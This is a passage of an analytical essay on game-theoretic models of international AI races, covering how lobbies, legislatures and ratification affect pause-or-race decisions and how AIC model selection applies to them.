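The shortfall definition needs a standard, which is hard to find for a divided state. If half the citizens put C at 10 and half put it at 1, racing against a rival that has paused is a mistake for one half and the right choice for the other. An analyst can average their payoffs, but giving both halves equal weight is a political judgement. Economists often use a more cautious standard and call a policy bad only if some alternative would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody. By that standard, neither racing nor pausing is bad here. Majority rule does not always supply a standard either, because majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

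The difference definition avoids this problem but is too easy to satisfy. No two countries differ only in power, so domestic politics will matter at least a little in almost every case.

Anyone who claims that domestic politics made a policy worse has to know what a unitary state would have done, and this takes a worked-out model. Suppose two equal rivals are racing and a critic blames the AI companies' lobbyists. If C is 1, the single-actor model already predicts a race, so the lobbyists add nothing to the explanation. If C is 3, the model allows either a mutual race or a mutual pause, and the lobbyists may have determined which one occurred, but so may distrust between the rivals. The race needs a domestic explanation only if C is 10. Fearon concludes that domestic theorists need a developed systemic theory as their baseline, and that systemic theorists need an account of what states want,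 much of which comes from domestic politics.

### Three grades of change

Objecting that states are not really single actors is not enough, because the same objection applies to whatever a modeller puts in their place. Powell (2017) points out in *Research Bets and Behavioral IR* that the actors in most models of international relations are aggregates such as states, ministries, interest groups and political parties. A model that divides the United States into a president, a Congress and three AI companies still treats Congress as one player, although it has 535 voting members. Modellers have to stop somewhere, and they can sensibly decide where by asking whether the next division changes what the model predicts.

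An addition to the model that drops the single-actor assumption is a relaxation. Its results can relate to the baseline in three ways.

A relaxation is a **parameter shift** if the baseline can give the same results with different values of its existing parameters. For example, a lobby that makes a government care more about winning may only raise W. In that case, the baseline with a higher W would make the same prediction, even if the account of the lobby is true.

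A relaxation supplies a **measurable source** if a domestic fact fixes a parameter's value and so gives a new claim to test. Suppose a November election will replace a government that puts C at 1 with one that puts it at 10. The baseline can represent both governments, but it doesn't specify when C will change. Someone who knows the election date and the candidates' views can predict the month policy will change, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

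A **changed prediction** is an outcome, or a direction of effect, that the baseline model cannot produce with any parameter values. An example is the voting cycle among racing, careful development and a pause.

For the test to be fair, the modeller must find one set of values that works in every situation the relaxation covers, because with new values for every vote the baseline could reproduce anything. Each country may have its own W and C, since a unitary state need not share its rival's goals. Roussel and colleagues use one C for both states and leave separate beliefs about C to future work, but giving each country its own C doesn't add a domestic actor.

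By this test, a relaxation does not change the prediction if it only selects one of the baseline's equilibria. For example, when C is 3, a pause is possible in the baseline, but adding lobbyists makes a race certain. Lowering C to 1 in the baseline also makes a race certain.

### A legislature that votes on racing

If a legislature only has to choose between racing and pausing, and everyone knows its members' preferences, it behaves like a single actor, even though it looks like the clearest case of a divided state.

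Roussel and colleagues' two conditions for pausing have the same form, C ≥ W × K − 1. K is a number that depends on the danger of racing, the technological uncertainty and the country's chance of losing. If W is above zero, the condition can also take the form

(C + 1) / W ≥ K.

The left side contains everything a member of the legislature cares about, and the right side contains only facts about the race. Call the left side the member's caution. For equal rivals at the values used above, K is 2.59 if the rival pauses and 9.86 if it races. Here is an invented legislature of five:

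| Member | C | W | Caution | Vote if the rival pauses | Vote if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Race | Race |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Pause | Race |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | Pause | Race |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 11 | Pause | Pause |
| 5 | 9 | 0.5 | 20 | Pause | Pause |

The legislature votes four to one to pause if the rival pauses and three to two to race if the rival races. Member 3, who is in the middle of the scale, is on the winning side both times. Majority rule guarantees this, because if the middle member wants to pause, so does everyone more cautious, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies if the middle member wants to race, since everyone less cautious does too. The legislature therefore behaves like a single state with a C of 2 and a W of 0.5, and a rival that knows the members' views faces the same game it would face against that state.

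The member whose vote settles the matter is called pivotal, and the voting rule determines who that is. If a pause needed four votes out of five, member 2 would be pivotal. If it needed all five, member 1 would be pivotal, and the country would race whatever its rival did. The rule is public, so it would be a measurable source if researchers could also measure the members' views. Until they can, adding a legislature of this kind is a parameter shift.

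Members may also disagree about how dangerous racing is. K then differs between members, so they can no longer be ranked on one scale. A single-actor model can still match the majority's behavior, because a state with two policies, facing a rival with two, has few possible strategies. When technological uncertainty is 0.1, as here, a member who would pause against a racing rival would also pause against a pausing one, on any plausible estimate of the danger. The majority will therefore either always race, always pause or copy its rival. A unitary state with a W of 1 does each of these at some value of C.

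The equivalence covers only what the country does, not how well the policy serves its people. Suppose W is 1 for everyone, three members put C at 1, and two put it at 1,000. If the rival pauses, the legislature votes to race. By our calculation, each member of the majority gains 0.07 and each member of the minority loses about 122. If payoffs can be compared between people, this is a terrible policy, and domestic politics matters enormously by the shortfall definition. Yet a single actor with a C of 1 would have made the same choice, so we can ignore the division when forecasting the race but not when judging the policy.

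### What can break the equivalence

The pivotal member stands in for the legislature only because four conditions hold, each of which can fail: preferences are known, the options are few and fixed, the members stay the same, and nobody acts without a vote.

**Private information.** Take two equal rivals that both put C at 3 and W at 1. Each wants to pause if the other will, but we calculate that pausing is worthwhile only if the other is at least 48 percent likely to pause. A government that can't tell who is pivotal in the rival's legislature may estimate a lower chance and race. A secretive dictator would create the same doubt, so a single-actor model can represent this problem if it includes private information. The single-actor assumption is much harder to defend when information is divided inside a country. If a company knows that its system is unsafe and the government does not, no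 single set of beliefs describes the country.

Governments that negotiate an agreement choose among many possible versions of it. If the versions differ in only one respect, such as the length of a pause, a pivotal member usually still exists. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that under majority rule the middle member's favourite version beats every other, provided each member likes a version less the further it is from their own favourite. With two or more terms, there is usually no version that beats all the others. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that whoever controls the order of votes can then usually lead a majority from any version to any other. Gan's monitored pause already has two terms: how much monitoring to pay for and when the pause ends. The problem gets harder if the executive and the legislature must both agree, because each body then has its own pivotal member.

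**Changes of decision-maker.** A government that expects to lose office may want to limit what its successor can do, for instance by signing a treaty that is hard to leave. A single actor with consistent goals has no such motive, because it trusts its own later choices. It may still limit those choices to influence a rival, for example to make a threat more believable, so the treaty alone is not enough to tell which motive led to it. The clearest evidence of the domestic motive would be a government that binds its successor in ways that do not affect the rival's behaviour.

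A company might keep racing after its government has agreed to pause. If the company's choice alone determines the outcome, a single-actor model still works, with the company's payoffs standing in for the country's. Such a model is harder to apply when the government's choices also matter. If the government signs a pause while the company secretly advances, the country looks from abroad just like one that is cheating. The two cases differ in how the government treats inspectors. A single actor that had planned a breakout would not help inspectors expose it, but a government betrayed by its own company might.

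### The statistical case against extra parameters

Adding a domestic actor can make a model less simple in one sense but not another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* distinguishes theories that posit fewer entities from theories with fewer adjustable parameters. A legislature is an extra entity, but it adds no adjustable parameters if the modeller takes its voting rule and its members' views from public records. It may add many if the modeller chooses the members' views to make the model fit.

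Statisticians have a precise objection to adjustable parameters. A model with more of them will always fit past data at least as well, since it can bend to follow accidents in the data that will not recur. Hirotugu Akaike worked out in the 1970s how much to discount for this. His criterion, known as AIC, is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of parameters estimated from the data, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model with its best-fitting parameter values. A lower score is better. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, explain that the penalty is needed because, on average and with plenty of data, ln L is too high by about k as a measure of how well a model will predict new data. The factor of 2 is a historical convention.

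Suppose a single-actor model has three parameters and ln L = −20, and a model with domestic actors has six parameters and ln L = −18. The scores are

- 2 × 3 − 2 × (−20) = 46 for the single-actor model, and
- 2 × 6 − 2 × (−18) = 48 for the domestic one.

The domestic model fits better and still loses, because its three extra parameters cost 6 points and improve the fit by only 4.

Forster and Sober's *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994) uses Akaike's result to explain why simplicity is a virtue in a theory. On this account, scientists can prefer the simpler model because they expect it to predict better, without assuming that the world is simple.

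The single-actor model scores only slightly better here. Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb is that a model within 2 points of the best still has substantial support, and one more than 10 points behind has essentially none. Converting the scores into weights, as they recommend, gives the single-actor model 73 percent and the domestic model 27 percent. They would keep both models and draw conclusions from the two together.

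With few observations, the penalty has to be larger. The corrected score, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of observations. Burnham and Anderson advise using it unless there are more than about 40 observations per parameter, and call the failure to do so a pervasive mistake. Holding the two likelihoods fixed shows how much the correction matters:

| Observations | Score with three parameters | Score with six parameters |
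|---|---|---|
| 240 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| 20 | 47.5 | 54.5 |
| 13 | 48.7 | 62.0 |
| 8 | 52.0 | 132.0 |

With seven observations the six-parameter model has no score at all, because the correction divides by zero.

### Why one unfinished race is too little data

Nobody can run this test on AI races, because at most one has begun and none has finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still describes "a future AI race" in which officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

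Counting every month as an observation adds little independent data, because policy in one month mostly continues policy from the month before. Sixty months might contain only a handful of independent decisions. Colorado State University's *AIC, AICc, QAIC, and AICc*, a help page for statistical software, therefore uses the "effective sample size" in the correction instead of a simple count.

The AI models also lack likelihoods. Roussel and colleagues' model either predicts a race or a pause with certainty, or allows both without assigning a probability to either. If it predicts a race and the country pauses, L is zero and the model is rejected. Avoiding that would require adding a chance of error to each state's choice, which means another parameter. And since a state's choice depends only on (C + 1)/W, a country that fears catastrophe a good deal may act identically to one that cares little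 about winning, and no record of choices, however long, could separate C from W.

Oatley's worry about mistaking international causes for domestic ones applies here too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says both market competition and an arms race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints on AI, and a single case will not show which of them was responsible.

None of this counts in favour of the single-actor model. Burnham and Anderson stress that smaller effects often become visible only as the sample grows, so the best model depends on how much data there is. If a criterion selects the simpler model when data are scarce, companies and legislatures may still matter, but there is not yet enough data to estimate their effects.

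### What can take the place of the test

Checking the direction of an effect takes less data. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a higher C never turns a pause into a race, and a higher W never turns a race into a pause, if the rival's choice stays the same. A relaxation in which greater fear of catastrophe made a government race would reverse the first effect, whatever the exact numbers. This test works only where the baseline predicts a clear direction. The safety level of a racing state has no clear effect because it moves the two thresholds for pausing in opposite directions.

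Another check is Levins's test of whether models with different simplifications agree. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage for the winner favours restraint, and they note that this matches Armstrong and colleagues' work and a 2024 article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. A country's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much it minds the rival's strength. Work on alignment, which makes a system do what people intend, slows the growth of capability, so each country cuts it to the minimum. The paper attributes this to rivalry, but if a country's precautions slow only its own progress, it gains by cutting them at any value of ψ, even zero, because the payoff leaves out the harm from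 a disaster. A hawkish lobby that raised ψ would therefore not change how much alignment work the country does. The result about the winner's advantage thus seems to need a payoff in which countries fear catastrophe, and a modeller who adds a domestic actor should check that the new result does not depend on a similar omission.

Few arms races have finished. Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* (1958) listed thirteen since 1840, the last of which, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was still under way when it was published. With thirteen observations, the six-parameter model in the table above trails by 13 points, so even the whole list could not support a model with several domestic actors unless those actors improved the fit a great deal. Individual cases can still show that a mechanism exists, for example that a legislature has blocked an arms treaty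 its president wanted. They are better evidence about elections and ratification, which work much the same way whatever the treaty covers, than about the gains and losses from racing. An AI system built in a hurry might escape its developers' control and endanger both rivals, a risk that Britain and Germany did not face when they raced to build battleships. Governments also ordered those ships themselves, while private companies now decide much of the pace of AI.

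## Lobbies and power holders counted in the national payoff

A company can shape an AI race by getting its government to give weight to its interests, even if the company makes none of the decisions itself. Economists worked out how this happens with import tariffs. Their method is easy to apply to Roussel and colleagues' model, but their evidence comes only from trade.

### How lobbies pay for policy

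The standard account of lobbying is *Protection For Sale* (1992, journal article 1994), by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman. In their model, some industries have lobbies. Each lobby tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible set of tariffs, and makes its best offer given what the other lobbies offer. The government then picks the tariffs it likes best, based on total contributions and the welfare of voters as a whole.

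Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, replace the bidding with bargaining, which leads to the same tariffs. Their government maximises

β × (national welfare) + (1 − β) × (contributions),

where β is a weight between 0 and 1. Whatever a lobby pays, the government receives, so the payments cancel out when the two sides choose the tariffs that leave them the most to share. The government ends up acting as if it were maximising

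β × (national welfare) + (1 − β) × (welfare of the lobbies' members).

The second formula no longer includes contributions, so a government that takes money from lobbies chooses like a single actor whose goals blend the nation's and the lobbies'.

Setting β to 1 leads to free trade. So does giving every industry a lobby and making every citizen a member of one, because the lobbies' combined interests then match the nation's. Lobbying distorts policy in this model only when some people have a lobby and others don't. By the same logic, an AI company would have less effect on policy if the people who would suffer most from a catastrophe had an equally strong lobby.

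### Giving a company a weight in the decision to race

Our example uses Roussel and colleagues' model with two equal rivals, a safety level of 0.85 for a racing state and a technological uncertainty of 0.1. We invented the players' numbers and did the arithmetic ourselves. Each nation has a winner's advantage W of 0.7 and a loss-of-control cost C of 2. It pauses if its rival pauses, because C is above the threshold of 0.81, but races if its rival races, because the threshold is then 5.91. A mutual pause and a mutual race are therefore both equilibria.

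One of the two countries has an AI company that cares more about winning and less about losing control, with a W of 1 and a C of 0.5. If the government gives the company a weight of 0.6, it acts on these blended values:

- W = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88
- C = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1

The threshold for pausing against a pausing rival rises to 0.88 × 2.59 − 1 = 1.28. The government's C is now below this threshold, so the government races regardless of what its rival does. The rival has no lobby and would have kept a mutual pause, but it too races once it faces a country certain to race.

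| Weight on the company | W | C | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | Choice if the rival pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0.81 | Pause |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 1.40 | 1.12 | Pause |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 1.28 | Race |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.59 | Race |

The government's action changes when the weight reaches about 0.52. Below that, the company's influence makes the government less cautious but does not change its action.

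So the lobby makes a race certain where a pause had been possible. But a country with no lobby whose citizens had a W of 0.88 and a C of 1.1 would make the same choice, and its rival would respond in the same way, so this lobby is a parameter shift. Averaging works here, as it did when citizens and a company differed only over C, because W and C never multiply each other in the model.

The company's success leaves it worse off than a mutual pause would have. A mutual pause would have been worth 0.5 to the company and 0.65 to the nation, while the mutual race is worth 0.35 to the company and 0.25 to the nation. The company would have received 0.63 if its country had raced alone, but the rival races too. A company with these payoffs should oppose a pause by its own country alone and support an enforceable pause on both countries.

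Blending stops working if the company cares about something that the baseline leaves out. Suppose the company earns money from fast development, whoever finishes first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country with no serious rival always pauses, since cutting corners can't improve its chance of winning. A government that gives the company a weight of 0.6 would still race if the company's extra revenue is worth more than about half of a safe win (0.525 by our calculation). No values of W and C reproduce that result, so it is a changed prediction against this baseline. But the change comes more from adding the revenue than from dividing the country, because a unitary state that profited from speed would also race. Abraham and colleagues' repeated game already includes interim returns from AI, so against that baseline the same lobby would probably be a parameter shift.

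### What lobbying data would add

In trade, the lobbying model earns its place by predicting which industries get protection. For each industry, the tariff t satisfies

t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (β/(1 − β) + α)] × (z / e).

Here I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not, α is the share of the population that lobbies represent, z is domestic output divided by imports, and e measures how strongly imports respond to prices. An industry with a lobby gets more protection when z is high, because its owners gain more from a higher price and the country loses less. An industry without a lobby gets less protection when z is high. A model that included only the country's overall preference for tariffs could not predict this pattern.

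Goldberg and Maggi compared the formula with American non-tariff barriers in 1983. The effects ran in the predicted directions, although the one for industries with lobbies was not statistically significant. They cautioned that this was not strictly a test, because they had no well-specified rival theory to compare it with. Other economists are less impressed. Wilfred Ethier, in *Selling 'Protection For Sale'*, considers it an open question whether the wider theory of trade policy behind the formula is relevant.

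Their most surprising result was the size of β, the weight on welfare, which they estimated at 0.98. That leaves only 0.02 for contributions, though they could reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare. With a weight of 0.02 on the company, the government in our AI example has a W of 0.706 and a C of 1.97, and it still pauses if its rival does.

The gap between 0.02 and the required 0.52 is larger than it looks because our example values a safe win at 1 for both the company and the nation, whereas the trade model counts money. If β were 0.98, the government would switch to racing only if the company valued a safe win at about 53 times as many dollars as the whole nation does. An estimate from tariffs may not hold for AI. But the claim that AI companies have bought their government's policy on racing implies far more influence than this research found in trade, at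 least if the influence works through contributions.

The choice between racing and pausing comes up too rarely for such an exercise, but researchers could compare smaller decisions, such as dozens of state bills on AI, and check whether the outcomes depend on which interests have lobbies. A weight estimated this way would be based on measurement and could replace our invented 0.6.

Lobbies can also have an effect that a blended single actor cannot reproduce. In a later trade model, Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare's *A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements* (2007), governments sign trade agreements partly to protect themselves from their own lobbies. Investors put money into industries that they expect the government to protect, and by the time those industries start lobbying, the misplaced investment has already cost the country something. A government that foresees this can gain by binding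 itself with an agreement. If this motive is strong enough, more politically motivated governments cut tariffs more deeply.

This reverses the effect in our AI example, where more weight on the company can only make a pause harder to reach. A single actor has no reason to bind itself in this way, so adding domestic actors does change the prediction, but the prediction is about tariffs. To apply the result to AI, a modeller would have to show that a government expects to regret giving in to AI companies later and that a treaty would stop it from doing so.

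### Winning abroad and losing at home

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that citizens could lose even if their country wins the race to superintelligence. It starts from an assumption made by people who favour racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over all the others. Whoever controlled the system within that state, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over everyone else in the country, and a coup would be much more likely to succeed. Racing adds to the danger because a hurried, secret project leaves little room for public oversight.

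Katzke and Futerman count this danger, along with war and loss of control, in the payoff of a single state, and conclude that the United States and China are in a trust game. Two entries in their payoff table appear to be misplaced. As printed, the table makes cooperation the better choice even against a rival that defects, which would leave one equilibrium instead of the two they describe.

They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers these two outcomes equally bad. A state that cares only about its survival will build superintelligence, because doing so carries the lower risk.

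The example leaves out the danger to democracy, so let d be the chance that a system under firm American control ends democracy at home, and suppose citizens regard that as equally bad. The risk from building is then 10 percent plus 90 percent of d. If citizens put d above about 11 percent, this exceeds the 20 percent risk from holding back, and they should want their country to hold back.

The people who expect to control the system may not count d as a loss. If so, they compare 10 percent with 20 percent and build. They have even more reason to build if they would enjoy the power. The argument therefore favours restraint only if the decision-makers share the citizens' fear of a takeover. A state can survive the end of its democracy, so Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states act to preserve their own survival doesn't guarantee that they do.

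In Roussel and colleagues' model, the citizens' fear works like a lower value of the parameter W, and the rulers' hopes work like a higher one. These shifts could still have a measurable domestic source, such as a law specifying who can give orders to the system and who can overrule them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to race, hopes that the constitution's checks and balances will hold. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could restrain so much power. An advocate of racing can also reply that a Chinese victory would be worse for American democracy than an American one. That may well be true, but American restraint would not make a Chinese victory certain. In Katzke and Futerman's example, it leaves an 80 percent chance that China builds nothing.

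### The race as an argument against regulation

Companies may also influence what a government believes. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that officials and companies use the race with China as a reason to block regulation at home. He calls the policy of winning first and regulating later the "Regulation Sacrifice".

Much of his evidence comes from what companies told the American government in March 2025, when it asked for advice on an AI action plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state laws could weaken national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. The argument predates the current race, since Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

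*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes a trade association, a lobbyist and a set of adverts that all cited China in support of a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law. The quotations are good evidence that the industry uses this argument, but the ban's failure shows that the argument doesn't always succeed.

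Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that doubt about the rival matters more to the lobbyists' argument than claims about the prize. The nation in our example, with a W of 0.7 and a C of 2, will pause if it thinks its rival is at least 42 percent likely to pause. If lobbyists persuade it that the winner takes everything, so that W is 1, it will need to be 79 percent sure. But no claim about the prize can make it race against a rival that is certain to pause, because even the highest possible W gives a threshold of only 1.59, which is below the nation's C of 2. To get a race, the lobbyists also have to create doubt about the rival. Abiri reports that American officials reject a global pause on these grounds, saying that authoritarian competitors would ignore it.

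A single-actor model with uncertainty about the rival can represent all of this, whether the government's beliefs came from a lobbyist or an intelligence report.

The rivalry may be real even if companies profit from talking about it. In 2018, Xi Jinping told Communist Party leaders to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, a goal that American lobbying does not explain. Abiri himself finds a similar pattern in China, where the government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023. Two very different political systems eased regulation while talking about a race, as Waltz would expect of similarly placed states. The comparison is rough, because China kept its security assessments and content controls, and Abiri warns that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements.

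Roussel and colleagues cite another reply, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the call to prohibit it. This is a reasonable objection to a pause by the United States alone, but it is much weaker evidence that China would reject a pause that bound both countries.

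Abiri answers three more arguments for speed. One is that democracies should develop the technology first so that their values shape it. He replies that stolen or leaked models would soon put it in other hands. Another is that safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems, but he says researchers with full access still can't explain why current models misbehave. The third is that early leads compound, while safety discoveries spread to everyone. He replies that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology helped the countries that followed them.

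The first answer depends on how long a lead lasts. Abiri cites a public ranking of chatbots in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. If leads shrink that quickly, W is smaller than the lobbyists say, and a well-informed government has less reason to race. But a ranking of chatbots is weak evidence about superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson concede that an AI system able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow its improvement.

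People who make a false argument for racing may still believe it. Abiri thinks that companies exaggerate the threat to avoid oversight, but that many policymakers want security and are too quick to assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. The companies' requests are also mixed. In its submission, Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to using AI and to build up the government's ability to test powerful models. A company that only wanted to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to make the second request.

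Companies may owe some of their influence to expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes their vast lobbying budgets and close relationships with decision-makers, but also the technical knowledge that lets them shape the wording of rules. It reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise. A government that depends on companies to tell it how dangerous their systems are may adopt their estimate of C without taking any money from them. The weight on contributions in a trade model would not capture this influence.

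Public opinion can suggest how far policy is from what citizens want. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Even if the poll is accurate, it does not explain why a government would race against these wishes. The government may be listening to companies, or it may expect China to race.

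If China accepted inspections of its laboratories, companies' reactions could separate the two explanations. A company that sincerely feared a Chinese lead should become more willing to accept limits at home, while one that used the race as a pretext would look for another argument against them.

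## A legislature that must approve the agreement

A legislature with a veto can stop a government from doing what it wants, whereas a lobby changes what the government wants. The theory of such vetoes developed from work on trade and arms control, and it contains no findings about AI.

### Negotiating at two tables

In what Putnam calls a two-level game, a leader sits at two tables at once. A foreign leader sits across the international table, and legislators, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit around the domestic one. The two leaders reach a tentative agreement, which the domestic groups then accept or reject. These groups cannot amend it, because any change would reopen the talks with the other country.

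A country's win-set is the set of agreements its domestic groups would accept. A deal has to lie in both countries' win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Requiring a two-thirds vote instead of a simple majority shrinks the win-set. So does anything that makes going without a deal less harmful at home, which is why Putnam expects self-sufficient countries like the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains.

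Ratification in this sense does not require a vote or a democracy. Japan's military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930, and a trade union that can wreck an austerity programme has an informal veto over it.

Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority already favoured what the other countries were demanding but could not get it adopted on its own. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted a stimulus he privately wanted.

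Bonn could also have been a simple exchange between three single actors, each doing something it disliked in return for something it liked. That account does not easily explain why President Carter freed oil prices. Germany and Japan had kept their promises more than six months earlier, and the agreement contained no protection against an American default, so he could have taken the benefits and done nothing. But a single actor might also have kept its promise to protect its reputation, so the episode does not settle which account is right.

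Putnam suggests a sharper test of the single-actor model. A single actor should value a foreign concession by its total worth to the country, while a leader who needs votes should value it by how many undecided people it wins over. If negotiators regularly aim concessions at the other country's swing voters, even when a different concession would be worth more to that country as a whole, the single-actor model is incomplete.

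He also argues that a divided country can be easier to reach agreement with than a united one. Suppose there are two possible agreements, X and Y, and 45 percent of a country's voters want X and prefer no deal to Y. Another 45 percent want Y and prefer no deal to X. The remaining 10 percent prefer Y but would accept X. Either agreement would pass by 55 to 45. If instead 90 percent wanted X and preferred no deal to Y, only X could pass.

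The 10 percent are pivotal because they are in the majority whichever agreement comes up. The legislature therefore approves exactly the same agreements as a single state that liked Y best, X second and no deal least. A model can represent this kind of division as a parameter shift, by changing the preferences of a single state.

### The advantage of tied hands

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain from being unable to make concessions. If the other side can see that a law or a legislature rules out a poor offer, it has to make a better one or go without a deal. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. The American secretary of state used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks by repeatedly warning the Panamanians that at least sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty.

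Suppose countries A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers will choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. If A's share is x, the product is x(1 − x), which is largest when x is 0.5.

Now suppose that A's legislature rejects any share below 0.6. The product falls as x rises above 0.5, so the best split that can pass is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A's government gets more because its legislature would reject an even split. But if B also has a legislature, which rejects any share below 0.45, the two minimums add up to 1.05 and no deal is possible, even though both governments would have accepted half.

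A modeller could keep A as a single actor and try to represent the legislature by raising d, the value that A places on having no deal. A's gain is then x − d, and the product (x − d)(1 − x) is largest when x = (1 + d)/2. Setting d at 0.6, the smallest share A's legislature will approve, gives A 0.8, because a Nash bargainer gets the value of having no deal plus half of what is left. Setting d at 0.2 gives A the correct share of 0.6. But a state with a d of 0.2 would also accept 0.55 if B's legislature insisted on 0.45, and A's legislature would reject that deal.

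| How the model represents A | A's share if B has no legislature | A's share if B's legislature needs 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Single actor, no deal worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Single actor, no deal worth 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Single actor, no deal worth 0.6 | 0.8 | No deal |
| Government whose legislature needs 0.6 | 0.6 | No deal |
| Single actor with a cut-off at 0.6 | 0.6 | No deal |

No value of d gives the right answer in both columns, so adding the legislature changes the prediction of a baseline whose only parameter is d. The last row shows that a single actor can still match the legislature's result if its payoffs jump, so that a share of 0.59 is worse than no deal and a share of 0.6 is much better. A country might have such payoffs if it believed it could defend itself with 60 percent of the permitted computing power but not with less. The new prediction therefore comes from the cut-off,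 which a modeller can include without adding domestic actors.

A's government would rather have half the prize than nothing. If B's legislature stands firm, A's government therefore has a reason to look for a way to bypass its own legislature, which a single actor with a cut-off would not have.

### When a tough legislature helps

Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that a small win-set excludes good deals as well as bad ones, so it is not obvious that a negotiator should want one. In a 1997 article that modelled trade negotiations, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff found that a hawkish legislature helps its negotiator only if it is not too hawkish.

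Most early models put a legislature on only one side. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) puts one on each side. In its model, if one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the first gets a better deal than if neither had a constraint, and the second gets a worse one. Similarly, in our example, A still gets 0.6 if B's legislature needs 0.3, but gets nothing if it needs 0.45.

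The conjecture has some support in trade. Meunier and her co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade negotiations with the United States to the bargaining power that its unusual institutions give its negotiators. This is an interpretation of particular negotiations, and a theorist who treats states as single actors could attribute the same successes to the size of the European market.

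In many of these models, the legislature acts only once, choosing between the proposed deal and no deal. But legislators may vote down an acceptable deal because they expect a better one. Putnam suggests in a footnote that this may explain Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's opposition to the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but does not pursue the idea. Humphreys builds his model around it. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and any offer they agree on goes to a ratifier, who can send them back for another round. All three prefer any deal to none, so on the older view the ratifier would approve whatever the negotiators agreed on and would not affect the outcome.

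In one of Humphreys's cases, the negotiators divide a sum of money, and the ratifier receives a small fraction of what its own negotiator gets. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent for both negotiators. Without a ratifier, the country that receives the first offer gets a share of 0.47. If it has a ratifier that loses only 5 percent per round, its share rises to 0.66 (our calculation from Humphreys's formulas), because the other side has to satisfy the ratifier, which is more patient than the negotiator.

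Humphreys notes that the outcome is the same as if the other side were bargaining with the ratifier alone. A single actor as patient as the ratifier would therefore get the same share, so adding this legislature too only changes a parameter of the single-actor model. The effect disappears if the ratifier gets no part of the gains, because it then has nothing to gain by waiting. Many earlier models, including Jongryn Mo's 1995 model of domestic agents with a veto, assume that each player cares only about its own share. Humphreys argues that this assumption hides the ratifier's influence.

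He finds that ratifiers help their negotiators in a very wide class of games when failure would hurt everyone. The exceptions are games in which the negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide. In an example where each negotiator values a deal in the next round at 40 percent of the same deal now, a patient ratifier lowers one negotiator's payoff from 9 to 8.3 and the other's from 10 to 9.7. An AI pause may be closer to this exception than a tariff agreement is, because delay is dangerous and half a pause may be worth little.

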